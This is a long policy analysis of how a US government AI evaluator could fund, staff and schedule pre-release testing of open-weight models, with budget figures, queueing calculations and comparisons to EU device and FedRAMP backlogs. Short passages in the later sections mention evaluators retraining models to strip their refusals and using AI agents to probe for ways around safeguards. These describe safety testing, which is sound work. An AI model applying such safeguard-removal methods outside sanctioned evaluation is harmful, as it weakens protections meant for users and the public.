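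Congress avoided a shutdown in October 2026 by passing a stopgap early. The House approved it by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and President Trump signed it the next day, as Carrasco reported for an association of university financial-aid officers. It funds the government at 2026 levels until 11 December. In November, science agencies' funding for the rest of the fiscal year was still unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Congress has recently finished its budgets in February or March, about halfway through the fiscal year they cover (Education Week, 2026).

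A shutdown would be particularly damaging under a mandate. At 40 models a year, developers would submit about five during a 43-day closure. They would have to either delay release because of a dispute in Congress unrelated to AI or release the models untested. Congress could reduce the problem by classing evaluators as essential staff, who work through a shutdown but are normally paid only afterwards.

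A stopgap budget normally lets an agency continue last year's work at last year's funding level, but not use the money to start anything new. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists this ban on new activities among the standard terms. If a testing mandate took effect on 1 October during a stopgap, CAISI could be legally required to test every covered model but have to wait five months for the money to expand. The drafters of a mandate should either write an exception into the stopgap or delay the start until a full budget has passed.

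Annual votes do have some advantages, because they give Congress a regular chance to ask what the agency has achieved and to correct a president's priorities. The House committee that gave CAISI less than the president requested also rejected the president's plan to abolish a $175 million programme for small manufacturers. A yearly vote could also help an evaluator that a future White House wanted to close.

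### Paying for a sudden rise in releases

Budgets respond to new technology about a year late. The administration published its 2027 request in April 2026, and IFP points out that officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Developers have released at least 17 large open-weight models since the start of July, and Congress has not yet voted on the request. If Congress provides the money in March 2027, the first new evaluators will probably not start work until the summer.

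The administration has a few ways to find money sooner. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so the agency's leaders could move some of it to CAISI. Raising CAISI from $10 million to $84 million this way would take almost a tenth of the flexible money. The money would come from other NIST laboratories, in a year when the president has already asked to cut quantum research by about a third and biotechnology by slightly more. Even if NIST's lawyers found a way to move that much, it would exceed the maximum that appropriators set for CAISI.

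The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund is a better source for emergencies. It typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments, which would pay for servers or short-term contract work but not for permanent staff. Other agencies can also buy evaluations from CAISI. The Energy Department, for example, could pay CAISI to test whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. IFP rightly calls such purchases piecemeal, since CAISI can't hire a biologist for four years when it doesn't know whether anyone will order a biology test.

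### The halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed from its website a section describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without giving a reason. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

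CAISI was entirely publicly funded at the time. The developers whose models it tested had no fee to withhold and no five-year agreement to renegotiate, but the public still lost access to the results. The halt is good evidence that public funding changes whom an evaluator depends on but does not make it independent.

Security may have been part of the reason. The president's order of 2 June set up classified testing of cyber capabilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Details of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, so some secrecy is sensible. But security can't easily explain a halt to all model assessments, including those that compare prices or mathematics scores. The halt also seems inconsistent with the budget request two months earlier, in which the administration asked Congress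 for $5 million for research and publishing evaluations and proposed to judge CAISI by the number of reports it published.

The halt did not last, at least for foreign models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than three weeks after Budd's office released the letter. If officials are still holding back reports on American models, the public would learn about faults in Qwen and DeepSeek but not in Meta's models under a mandate run on the same terms, and users would get a distorted picture of which open-weight models were safe.

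Even when the government pays evaluators, a company that can influence the White House can still affect what happens to its model. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, including several business leaders.

Fees would not have prevented the halt either. The drug agency gets most of its review money from companies, yet the administration dismissed thousands of its staff in 2025. A law would protect evaluators more if it required them to publish a summary of each result within, say, 60 days, with an exception for details that would help attackers. Congress could write the same condition into CAISI's yearly appropriation. An official who wanted to withhold a report would then have to break the law or explain to Congress why the exception applied.

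### Splitting the bill

Mixed funding is common, even within the Commerce Department. Fees would fully offset the Patent Office's $5.16 billion budget for 2027, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. By contrast, the Senate draft lets the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees, about 2% of its budget. It does so with one clause that sets aside the general rule that fees go to the Treasury, and a bill could use almost the same wording to let CAISI keep fees.

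The natural split for AI is to use public money to build tests and evaluate foreign models, and fees to evaluate American ones. The table divides IFP's $84 million this way, allocating the costs of support staff and overheads in proportion to each kind of work. This division assumes that eight of the 40 covered models are American.

| Work | Cost a year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests and writing standards | $39.7 million | Taxpayers |
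| Bringing in expertise, sharing findings, international work | $22.1 million | Taxpayers |
| Evaluating 32 foreign models | $17.7 million | Taxpayers |
| Evaluating eight American models | $4.4 million | Developers |

Fees would therefore cover only about 5% of the cost, which might barely justify setting up a system to collect them. Taxpayers would still have to provide almost $80 million, eight times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

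It would make more sense for large AI companies to pay for half of the test-building too. CAISI already uses its tests on their closed models under voluntary agreements, so the companies would benefit from the tests they help fund. Their share would rise to about $24 million, or $4 million each if the six Accord companies split it equally. Taxpayers would pay the other $60 million, which is still much more than Congress has been willing to provide but less than the $100 million Obernolte wants to authorise.

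CAISI would also need a reserve. Ordinary appropriations expire at the end of the year, so an agency can't save them for a busy month. Covering six weeks of normal spending, about the length of the 2025 shutdown, would take roughly $10 million. Evaluating ten unexpected models at $343,000 each would add $3.4 million. The agency could save this $13 million from the companies' payments, as long as the law let it spend them without a new vote. In a surge, it would have to spend the money on computers, overtime and specialists already under contract, because six weeks is too short to recruit and train a new evaluator.

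In any mixed system, politicians may see the fees as a reason to withdraw the public share. The manufacturing programme that the president wanted to abolish, for example, has centres around the country that get federal grants, matched by state money and fees from the businesses they help. The 2027 request would have ended the federal grants and left the centres to support themselves. The House committee kept the $175 million, citing support from both parties and both chambers. The manufacturers who use the centres probably help to maintain that support, whereas few voters would notice if CAISI lost a similar amount.

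Drug law tries to prevent Congress from replacing public money with company fees by cutting off the fees if public funding falls below its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The same rule with a 2026 base year would protect only $10 million of public funding. Congress could then leave companies to pay the other $74 million, or 88% of the budget. The minimum should instead be based on the cost of specific work, for example the full cost of evaluating foreign models plus half the cost of building tests.

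The penalty for a shortfall in public funding would need to change as well. Drug companies lobby to keep public funding above the minimum because they would lose their reviews if the fees stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose much less if nobody could evaluate a free competitor's model, and each would save $4 million a year. So a shortfall should not stop the fees. The law could instead require the Commerce Department to make up the difference from its other funds, which would give the department a reason to defend CAISI's budget in Congress.

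## When would a backlog form?

Three evaluation teams could finish only 39 models a year, so they would fall behind if 40 were covered. Four teams could keep up. Models would wait an average of about 2.3 weeks for testing to begin, but that would grow to more than six weeks once staff took normal holidays. Five teams, or 30 people, would be safer. In Europe, a queue for medical devices grew to thousands because new rules took effect before there were enough reviewers. The US government's queue for cloud software disappeared within a year, though partly because officials narrowed the final review.

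### How a queue works

The 40 models a year and four weeks per model assumed earlier come to 160 weeks of work for one team. A team that works every week of the year can finish 13 models. Utilisation is the share of the teams' time that incoming work takes up:

utilisation = models a year ÷ (13 × number of teams)

The expected work would take up 103% of the capacity of three teams, 77% of four and 62% of five. Above 100%, the queue would keep growing without limit. Three teams would fall short by one model a year, but the queue would grow faster than that at first, because teams with nothing to do in a quiet week can't save the time for a busy one.

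The same lost time explains why models wait even when there are enough teams. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and some evaluations take longer than others. If a model arrived every nine days and each evaluation took exactly four weeks, four teams could start every evaluation immediately.

A rule known as Little's law links the length of a queue to the wait:

models waiting = models arriving per week × average wait in weeks

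If ten models are waiting on average and 40 arrive each year, Little's law gives an average wait of three months. The law holds for any stable queue, whatever causes the delays, so outsiders can use it to check an agency's claims about its speed.

### Four teams or five?

The standard formula for predicting the wait, which Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, assumes that models arrive at random and that evaluation times follow an exponential distribution. With that distribution and an average of four weeks, 37% of evaluations would take longer than four weeks and 14% longer than eight.

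Call the number of teams n, and the average number of busy teams a. Here a is 40 ÷ 13, or 3.08. The chance P that a new model has to wait is

P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + B)

where B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

The average wait in years is then P divided by the teams' spare capacity:

average wait = P ÷ (13n − 40)

With four teams, the probability P that a model has to wait is 0.54, and the spare capacity is 12 models a year. Dividing P by the spare capacity gives an average wait of 0.045 years, or about 2.3 weeks. By Little's law, an average of 1.8 models are waiting at any time. With five teams, P falls to 0.26 and the spare capacity rises to 25 models a year, so the average wait falls to about half a week.

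Some models would wait much longer than the average. With four teams, 46% of models would start evaluation at once, but 22% would wait more than four weeks. A fifth team would cut that 22% to about 4%.

Waits also rise steeply well before the teams run out of capacity. These are the figures for four teams, which can finish 52 models a year:

| Models a year | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
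| 30 | 58% | 0.6 weeks |
| 40 | 77% | 2.3 weeks |
| 45 | 87% | 5.3 weeks |
| 48 | 92% | 10.9 weeks |
| 50 | 96% | 23.8 weeks |

Increasing the number of models from 40 to 50 adds a quarter to the work but cuts spare capacity from 12 models to two, making the wait ten times as long. Even at 40 models, the office could never catch up with only three teams, though a budget official might want to cut one of the four because they are idle almost a quarter of the time.

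The biggest flaw in these numbers is that they assume staff work 52 weeks a year. American federal employees get 11 public holidays, and many get four weeks of leave, so 46 weeks is more realistic. Four teams could then finish only 46 models a year, and the average wait would be 6.3 weeks. Five teams would keep it to 1.1 weeks. But the exponential assumption probably exaggerates how much evaluation times vary. If every evaluation took exactly four weeks, waits would be roughly half as long.

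### Longer evaluations and more models

The next table assumes teams of six, as before, working all year. At IFP's rates, each team costs about $2.5 million a year for staff, overheads and outside experts, not counting computers.

| Workload | Teams | Staff | Cost a year without computers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models, four weeks each | 4 | 24 | $10.2 million | 2.3 weeks |
| 40 models, four weeks each | 5 | 30 | $12.7 million | 0.5 weeks |
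| 40 models, eight weeks each | 7 | 42 | $17.8 million | 6.3 weeks |
| 40 models, eight weeks each | 8 | 48 | $20.3 million | 1.7 weeks |
| 80 models, four weeks each | 7 | 42 | $17.8 million | 3.2 weeks |
| 80 models, four weeks each | 8 | 48 | $20.3 million | 0.9 weeks |
| 80 models, eight weeks each | 14 | 84 | $35.6 million | 2.6 weeks |

Six teams would not be enough if the number of models doubled to 80 a year or the time per model doubled to eight weeks. A mandate covering every notable release would have brought in about 80 models over the past year. Each evaluation could realistically take eight weeks if harder tests or studies with human volunteers become routine.

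Larger offices have shorter waits. Eight teams with 80 models are as busy as four teams with 40, but models wait an average of 0.9 weeks instead of 2.3, because one of eight teams is more likely to be free when a model arrives. Developers would therefore wait less if American, British and European evaluators shared a single queue than if the same total staff worked in three separate offices.

The same staff would also have to evaluate closed models. CAISI has averaged about 16 evaluations a year, mostly of closed models. If it continued at that rate and also evaluated 40 open-weight models, it would have 56 evaluations to do a year, more than four teams could keep up with. With five teams, the average wait would be about four weeks, and with six it would be less than a week.

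### Six models at once

Suppose six models arrive on the same day while three of the four teams are busy. The fourth team can start evaluating one of them immediately. All four teams are then busy, and one evaluation finishes about every week, so the other five models wait between one and five weeks. The last developer gets its result after about nine weeks.

The queue itself would last much longer, because new models would keep arriving. Four teams have spare capacity for only 12 models a year, so they would take an average of five months to clear the five models that had to wait. An office with five teams would probably have two free when the six models arrived, and it would clear the other four in about two months. A government shutdown as long as the one in 2025 would leave a queue of similar size, even if every team resumed its old work immediately afterwards.

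The cluster of releases in April 2026 would have been easier to handle. If developers had submitted their large models on the days they released them, and each evaluation had taken four weeks, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and the two versions of MiMo-V2.5 would have occupied all four teams by 22 April. Ling 2.6 would have waited 12 days and DeepSeek V4-Pro would have waited 24 days. The queue would then have cleared because no large model came out in May. More large releases that month would have extended the queue into the summer.

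### What the formula leaves out

Erlang's formula assumes that each team has all the specialists it needs, but an office might have to share the rarer ones between teams. If each evaluation needs two weeks of a biologist's time, an office with one biologist can finish at most 26 models a year, however many teams it has.

Some models would also need to be checked again. If evaluators found a serious problem in a quarter of the 40 models, and each needed a second full evaluation after the developer had fixed it, the teams would have 50 evaluations to do. With four teams, the average wait would then be almost 24 weeks. A one-week check of only the changed parts would add much less work, about the same as two or three extra models a year.

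Developers would also change their behaviour if they expected a long wait. They would have a reason to submit unfinished models to get a place in the queue, which would mean more resubmissions and longer waits for everyone. Others might rush to publish before the mandate took effect or give up on open weights. These last two responses would shorten the queue, but neither would show that the system was working.

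### Europe's medical devices

In 2017 the European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which took effect in May 2021. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation approved by national authorities. The new rules also applied to devices already on sale, so companies needed new certificates for thousands of them.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the bottleneck to the very small number of notified bodies when the rules took effect. New ones could not help quickly, because approving a notified body took an average of 842 days, according to the Commission's earlier attempt to deal with the problem, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

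By October 2022 the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but 21,376 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. Companies would have needed new ones to keep selling the devices covered by the old certificates. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

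Manufacturers had to apply by 26 May 2024 to get the extra time, according to the certification company BSI. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys the notified bodies, reports that they received 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, more than twice as many as in the four months before or the four months after.

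By the end of February 2026, notified bodies had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The gap of almost 15,000 overstates the queue, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates and others that the notified bodies had refused. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing a contract to certify a company's quality system.

Manufacturers cause some of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies found that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. A summary of an earlier survey, IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, attributes 58% of the certification time to manufacturers and 42% to notified bodies. Hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten the manufacturers' portion.

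Having more notified bodies has helped. Their number rose from 36 in January 2023 to 52 in early 2026, and they issued about 5,800 certificates in the year to February 2026. The later deadlines allowed more time, though the Commission calls them "only a short-term solution". Some of the demand also disappeared. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

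An AI mandate would avoid Europe's worst problem if it exempted models that developers had already published, since testing those could no longer prevent their release. It could still repeat the mistake of starting before the reviewers were ready. If the law took effect six months before any team could work, 20 models would be waiting when the teams started. Four teams would take an average of 16 months to clear that queue, and five would take about seven months.

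### Cloud software for the US government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies want to use. GSA (2025), the agency that runs it, acknowledges that in mid-2024 more than 75 services were waiting and authorisation took more than a year on average. FedRAMP (2025) says the program was "operating in crisis" in autumn 2024, with nearly 90 services in the backlog and a plan to finish only 50 in the coming year.

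Demand had outgrown FedRAMP. Companies submitted 67 packages in the 2023 financial year, while the programme was averaging fewer than 50 authorisations a year. A board that had authorised some of the services then stopped working for nearly a year, and temporary funding ran out.

In December 2024 FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also narrowed the final review, so that reviewers only had to check that agencies had the information to judge the risks, rather than try to eliminate every risk themselves. By the end of September 2025, FedRAMP had completed 144 authorisations in a year and cleared the backlog.

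FedRAMP did not do this by hiring. A copy of its roadmap lists a peak of 80 staff in January 2025, 20 in July and 28 at the end of September. Concentrating on one task and requiring less of each review evidently mattered more than the number of staff. An AI evaluator could also concentrate on one task for a while, but it would have to stop building new tests.

Little's law fits FedRAMP's numbers surprisingly well:

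| Queue | Waiting | Finished a year | Wait from Little's law | Wait reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, mid-2024 | More than 75 | Fewer than 50 | More than 18 months | More than a year |
| FedRAMP, July 2025 | Fewer than 15 | More than 200 | Less than four weeks | Less than five weeks |
| EU devices, February 2026 | About 14,900 on paper | 5,800 | 31 months | Mostly 13 to 18 months |

The July 2025 figures come from FedRAMP's progress report for that month, which records more than 100 authorisations in six months. The mismatch for medical devices suggests that only about half of the 14,900 applications were in the queue.

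FedRAMP had also not quite cleared its backlog, because its count left out companies without a sponsor. A company usually needed a federal agency to sponsor its service before it could reach the final review. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed a temporary route for some of the companies without sponsors, which the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes as a way to deal with some of the authorisation backlog. FedRAMP has also limited entry to its new, more automated process. According to its recap of the second pilot, the first group had only three places so that reviewers could meet a faster timetable. An AI evaluator could likewise report a short queue while developers waited for permission to join it.

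The new process has been slow to arrive. FedRAMP expected to open it to the public by the end of March 2026, but the pilot started late because of the government shutdown. The first full certification at roughly the old "moderate" security level went to the AI company Perplexity in November, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

Faster reviews help only if they still find the problems. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft product for sensitive government data even though its reviewers had a "lack of confidence" in assessing the product's security. Concerns about the product went back years, so pressure to clear the backlog can't fully explain the authorisation. But a narrower final review makes approvals like this more likely.

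The narrower review was defensible for cloud services because each agency still decides whether to use a product, but nobody makes a similar second decision about an open-weight model.

### What a month's delay costs

A month's delay can matter to an open-weight developer. Ten models set a new high score among open weights in the past year, and the first nine held the lead for a median of 15 days before another open model beat them. Five of the nine led for 15 days or less, and any one of those five would never have led if it had come out a month late while its rivals kept to their schedules.

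A fixed one-month delay would put open models a month further behind closed ones, which would matter to users, but it would not change the order of open releases or favour one open developer over another. A queue is less fair, because one company's evaluation might start at once while a competitor waited six weeks, on top of the four weeks that each evaluation takes.

By a rough calculation, delaying the release of Kimi K2.5 by a month would have wasted almost $6 million of its training cost. The computing to train it cost about $16 million by the earlier estimate, and Moonshot replaced it with K2.6 after 83 days, which works out to about $1.35 million a week. The estimate is probably too high, because Moonshot could have postponed K2.6 as well and some customers keep using a model after its successor appears.

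Moonshot might even gain from a delay if the mandate applied only to publishing weights. Until the weights were released, it could sell access to the model without competition from other companies hosting it. Google and Nvidia would have less to gain, because they release Gemma and Nemotron mainly for others to download. Businesses and researchers waiting to download those models would bear losses that don't appear in any developer's accounts.

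Some delay is useful for security. A few more weeks before GLM-5.3's release, for example, would have given more people time to install the Firefox fixes that the model could turn into attacks. But a queue delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it gives defenders no extra time if a dangerous model arrives when the queue is empty.

A fifth team looks cheap compared with these costs. For about $2.5 million a year, it would save each of the 40 models an average of 1.8 weeks, so each week of waiting avoided would cost about $35,000. That is less than 3% of the weekly cost for Kimi K2.5. With normal holidays, the fifth team would save 5.2 weeks per model, at about $12,000 per week avoided.

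## Which rules would keep reviews on time, and what would each give up?

For open-weight models, the best rule for a missed deadline is probably one short extension, after which the evaluator would need a court's approval to hold the model back. Evaluators would also miss fewer deadlines if they had less to do. A one-week screen of all 40 models, with full reviews for only the ten most capable, would halve their work, though a dangerous model might occasionally pass the screen. No deadline rule would stop a foreign developer from publishing without notice, so the government would also need evaluators on call to test such models soon after release.

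### If the evaluator is late

In its June 2026 blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology was commenting on, OpenAI proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time limit set by law. If CAISI doesn't finish in time for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could "deploy without penalty".

CAISI could not block a model under this plan even if it finished its review on time. It would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. So if CAISI missed a deadline, the public would lose a report.

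The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier Senate bill that is now defunct, combined a real veto with much the same rule for late reviews. The Commerce Department could review a model for up to 90 days and then ban it, and anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years. But because the bill prohibited releasing only banned models, a developer could publish if 90 days passed without a decision. Read literally, the bill also let a developer publish during the review, once it had submitted its own test results. Ninety days is also a long time for open-weight models, since Moonshot replaced Kimi K2.5 after 83 days.

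The MONITOR Act takes the opposite approach by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for that approval. If the final text has none, a late evaluator would delay the model's release.

The table shows what each rule would do if Congress paid for only two evaluation teams. Allowing for holidays, the two teams could finish evaluating 23 of the 40 covered models a year.

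| Rule | What happens after the deadline | Result with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | Developer may publish | At least 17 models a year come out without a finished evaluation |
| Release barred | Developer keeps waiting | Queue grows by 17 models a year |
| One extension | Evaluator gets a few more weeks | Same shortfall, a few weeks later |

The Institute for Security and Technology calls OpenAI's deadline rule the crux of the blueprint. It objects that the mandate "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because more models go out unchecked when CAISI is more overloaded. It suggests either funding CAISI fully or replacing automatic permission to release with a time-limited extension.

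This criticism is even stronger for open weights, for which OpenAI proposes no separate evaluation rule, because a late review could only warn people.

OpenAI says Congress should not start the mandate until CAISI has enough experts and equipment. This would only partly protect against delays, because an agency that is ready on the first day can lose staff later, as the US Food and Drug Administration did in 2025.

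### The case against a hard bar

A hard bar on release before evaluation would let an underfunded office block a lawful release by not getting round to the review. OpenAI faced an open-ended wait in the summer of 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank sees the episode as formalising government approval for new models.

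The administration had not yet settled the timelines for its tests. A week after the approval, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for a "consistent and repeatable approach". OpenAI has an interest in quick approvals, but a developer can plan around a six-week review much more easily than around one of unknown length.

Delays can also lead users to choose foreign models. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A hard bar would affect American open-weight developers most directly. If Nvidia had to wait ten weeks to release Nemotron while Moonshot released Kimi without asking permission, many people waiting for Nemotron would download Kimi instead.

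Courts might also strike down an open-ended bar on release. American courts have treated source code as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that officials who license speech must decide promptly and allow quick judicial review. Whether model weights count as speech is an open question, but a law with a firm time limit would be easier to defend.

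Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it is hard to object to an evaluation that has a time limit and doesn't block release by itself. He expects that the government would step in if a result were alarming enough, even without a specific power to do so, and that the major laboratories would cooperate. He is probably right about a company like OpenAI. But with open weights, the government would have to see the result before publication, and it wouldn't if the evaluation missed its deadline.

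### What each rule encourages

If a developer may release a model whenever its review runs late, a developer with a worrying model gains by slowing the evaluator down. It could hand over weights that don't run properly, answer questions slowly, or submit when the evaluator is busy. Congress could limit this by starting the clock only when a submission is complete and pausing it while the developer owes an answer. The 2024 bill started its 90 days when the department accepted the developer's notice. But then the agency could avoid missing deadlines by refusing to accept notices, so it should have to reject an incomplete submission within a few days or lose the right to reject it.

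With a hard bar, developers have every reason to cooperate, and also to submit unfinished models early to get a place in the queue.

The effect on budgets may matter more. When a late review doesn't delay any company's product, no company complains about a cut to the evaluator's funding, and voters are unlikely to notice until something goes wrong. Congress is already inclined to create duties without paying for them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gave its new office no special hiring powers and very little authority to charge fees, even though the office had to write its main rules within 180 days.

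A hard bar on release before review makes underfunding visible, because companies with models in the queue will demand more reviewers. This is roughly how drug companies came to accept fees. But the pressure would be weaker for open weights, because most of the developers in the queue would be Chinese companies with little influence in Congress. A White House that disliked a particular company could also delay its models by underfunding the review office.

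Anthropic suggests putting the risk of delay on the developer. One option in its framework would count it as a violation if the evaluator had too little time or access to evaluate the model properly. The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. The threat of a ban would matter even to an open-weight developer that had already published, because most of them plan to release another model within months. The idea suits a market of private evaluators, where a developer can hire one with time to spare, but if the only evaluator is a government office with a queue, the developer would be penalized for the office's delay.

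### One extension, then a court

A reasonable compromise would give the evaluator six weeks from a complete submission, plus one extension of up to four weeks. For the extension, it would have to tell the developer in writing which tests remained and why. After ten weeks the developer could publish, unless the evaluator had persuaded a court that its results so far showed a serious danger.

An extension works well when several models are released close together. In the April 2026 example from the previous section, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have waited 24 days for one of four teams and then spent 28 days in testing, missing a six-week deadline by ten days. Every other model in the cluster would have been on time. The proposed new agreement on drug fees contains a similar one-time extension.

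It matters whether the agency or the company has to go to court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered letting the government block a release and leaving the company to challenge the decision. An evaluator that had not finished its review would then benefit from its own lateness while the company sued. Anthropic's framework includes the option of making the agency sue instead, with fast-tracked cases and temporary orders for urgent dangers. For a late review, making the agency sue is fairer and might require only a few cases a year.

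Under the compromise, 17 models a year would still come out without a finished evaluation if CAISI had two teams, because extra weeks don't make up for missing staff. Evaluators might also start to treat ten weeks as the real deadline. Congress could discourage both by requiring CAISI to publish the number of extensions it used, and by making the Commerce Department move money to CAISI if it used more than, say, four in a year. Any deadline can also tempt reviewers to rush, as may have happened with drug reviews.

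### Giving evaluators less to do

The table estimates how much each change would save. A team-week is one week's work by a team of six, and a team can realistically supply 46 a year.

| Change | Team-weeks a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 models, four weeks each |
| Cover only models that set a new high score | 40 | Ten models, four weeks each |
| Screen every model, fully review a few | 80 | One week for each of 40, then four weeks for ten |
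| One full review per model family | 124 | One week for 12 updates, four for the other 28 |
| Early submission | 160 to 200 | Up to a week of testing repeated on each finished model |
| Automated testing | 80 | Half the staff time per model |
| Sharing the work with Britain | 80 | Each country evaluates 20 models |

The savings overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, an office that gave every update a one-week screen would already have most of the benefit of family reviews.

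#### Narrower thresholds

OpenAI wants the mandate "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems". This saves the most work, but someone has to identify those systems before release, and training compute, model size and general benchmark scores are all unreliable ways to do that.

Because any threshold will go out of date, it matters how easily officials can change it. The July FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary raise its thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions no power to lower them, so an overloaded office could quickly shed work but could not start covering small, efficient models that turned out to be dangerous. Under the stricter Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution,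 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That protects developers from sudden changes, but they can easily release two generations of models before Congress votes.

It would be better to let officials move a threshold in either direction, after public comment and with a yearly review. But an office with a long queue might raise the threshold to make its figures look better.

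#### A short screen

CAISI spent about a week on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a one-week screen of every covered model is realistic. Evaluators would run automated hacking and biology tests, retrain the model to try to remove its refusals, and compare the results with those of models already online. Developers could release a model that was clearly weaker than existing open models. The others would get four more weeks of review. Three teams could do all this, two fewer than the previous section recommends for full reviews, which would save about $5 million a year. Screens would need priority over the longer reviews, because otherwise a harmless model could wait a month for a one-week check.

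The US government already has a screen of this kind for closed models. The White House order of June 2026 lets developers ask officials whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model, and the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test. Only models above the threshold go on to the early-access stage. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also makes it harder for honest developers to prepare. Open-weight developers are at a particular disadvantage because the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

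The 2024 Senate bill would have saved the government even more time. Developers would have run a government-designed test and sent in the results. Officials would have scored those results against a standard rubric and chosen which models to review. But a developer that wants to pass has little reason to look hard for its model's best performance, and finding that performance is the most skilled part of an evaluation.

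Any screen would miss some dangerous models. If four of the 40 models were dangerous and the screen missed one dangerous model in ten, one would get through about every two and a half years. Evaluators would have to check to know the true miss rate, so it would be worth fully reviewing a few randomly chosen models that had passed. Three of these reviews a year would add 12 team-weeks of work.

#### One review per family

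A developer's first model of a given design would get a full review, and later versions would get a week-long check of what changed. At the past year's rate, about 12 of the 40 covered models would be later versions.

Defining an update is difficult. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation but doesn't propose any. The July FRONTIER Act would have left the criteria for a "substantial modification" to regulators. Anthropic offers the most useful wording, although its proposal covers when developers must publish safety documents. It would require a new document if a model is "materially more capable" than anything the developer has released before, or if the developer releases it with materially weaker safeguards.

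The capability test would have caught Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a test based on architecture would have missed. The part about safeguards matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Companies that modify someone else's model should also get the short check, though they may not have the original developer's records, which they would need to show what they changed.

#### Early submission

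Developers could give evaluators access before training finished. The evaluators would get the model running on their servers, find a suitable scaffold and run a first round of tests, then repeat the important ones on the finished weights. If they completed two weeks of the four-week review early, the developer would wait only two weeks.

This approach would shorten the delay for developers, but evaluators would do at least as much work as before. If they had to repeat a week of testing on every model, the total would rise to 200 team-weeks. The SAFE AI Act would take the approach furthest by placing government evaluators inside the companies. A weaker version is possible without any law, as when Moonshot opened its API twelve days before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

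The main risk is that the model changes after the tests, since developers often add a lot of ability in the last stage of training. A developer could give the evaluator a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the submitted weights that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone could later check the download against this code to confirm that the developer published the same weights. The final tests would still be necessary, because the hash can't be used to determine whether the final version is more dangerous than the draft.

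Early access also leaves unreleased weights on government computers for longer, where someone could steal them. A Chinese laboratory would be even less likely to agree to early access than to a review at the end.

#### Automation

Machines already run most standard tests, so the remaining savings would come from having AI agents choose scaffolds, look for ways around safeguards and read transcripts. CAISI and the security company Irregular have both used AI for parts of this work, and OpenAI suggests outside assessors do the same. The assumption that this would halve staff time is a guess. It may be too cautious for hacking tests and is probably too optimistic for biology tests, which are harder to automate.

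If every review uses the same agent, they will all miss the same problems, and developers can learn which ones. An agent might also underestimate a model because it failed to draw out the model's full capabilities. Evaluators could have people repeat a sample of the automated work, just as they would give some screened models a full review.

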